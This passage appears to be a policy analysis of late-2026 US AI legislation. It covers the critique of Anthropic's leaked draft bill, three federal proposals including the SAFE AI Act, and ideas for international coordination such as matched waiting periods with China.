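Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas in legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply at length and answers it:

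- On preemption, Cimino said that federal law should override state law only narrowly and in return for a stronger national standard. Mowshowitz thought the draft's standard was not strong enough to justify this.
- The draft would have made the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model. Cimino wanted a safeguard against political abuse. Mowshowitz thinks officials should be able to block first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI failures would be irreversible.
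- Cimino said the thresholds for harm came from California's law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

The thresholds show how following earlier practice can weaken a law. Legislators accepted them in SB 53 to help define which risks a company has to write about. Anthropic's draft would have applied the same thresholds to limit when the government could use its emergency power to stop a model.

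Amodei's November outline, which came six weeks after the leak, was stronger on several of these points. It would let the government block internal training as well as releases, and would leave states free to go further in most areas. It would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the law. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with Amodei on state laws and liability. Criticism may have contributed to the changes, though Cimino had already said that some of Amodei's newer ideas were not ready for the draft.

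A rule can be good even if the industry it covers supports it. DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs, and the limits still protected the ozone layer. But legislators who rely on companies for technical knowledge need people outside those companies who can tell them what a draft leaves out. Critics could point out what Anthropic's bill left out only because someone leaked it.

### Where the federal bills stood

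In early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would ask of companies:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
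- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm others, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act goes well beyond the state laws, and its evaluators resemble the ones Anthropic accepted voluntarily only weeks earlier. This supports the hopeful view that voluntary practices prepare the way for law, but passing a bill is much harder than drafting one. Sacks and other opponents of strict rules still have influence at the White House. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 but will still need either the president's signature or enough Republican votes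 to override a veto.

The SAFE AI Act could also take effect too late. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in the middle of 2027, they would start around the end of 2028. Amodei's warning about agents taking over the internet covers a period that ends in September 2027. Even if the danger came a year later than that, the Act's evaluators and speed limits would not yet be in place, and voluntary practices would have to address it.

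### From national law to international rules

Governments can regulate AI internationally through matching national laws as well as a treaty, and some matching disclosure laws have begun to appear. A large developer that sells in California, New York and Europe will have to describe its safety measures and report serious incidents in all three. These laws apply to any foreign company that meets their conditions and does business there, but not to a Chinese laboratory that stays out of those markets.

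Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", suggested starting with stronger domestic transparency about training, internal use and safeguards, because voters and officials cannot decide how fast AI should advance without that information. He would then build the means for international agreements that states can verify. A government that already has evaluators inside its country's laboratories could more easily show another government that those laboratories were keeping an agreement.

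National law could also change what companies want from foreign policy. The United States may now have little reason to bind its companies by treaty, as Chatham House argued. But if a law made American developers wait 60 or 90 days before using a new model for research, they would have a strong interest in getting Chinese developers to wait too. They might also lobby to repeal the law, especially if they thought China would never agree to a similar rule.

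Lifland doubts that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small, though he thinks Amodei believes it could. He thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, he would resume research as slowly as the lead allowed.

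Amodei rejects a pause, but the waiting period he proposes could serve a similar purpose, because he would let an agency lengthen it substantially. The United States could start with a 60-day wait and offer to extend it if China imposed one of its own, which would be a competitor-contingent commitment between states. Each country would need some way to check that the other's laboratories were really waiting.
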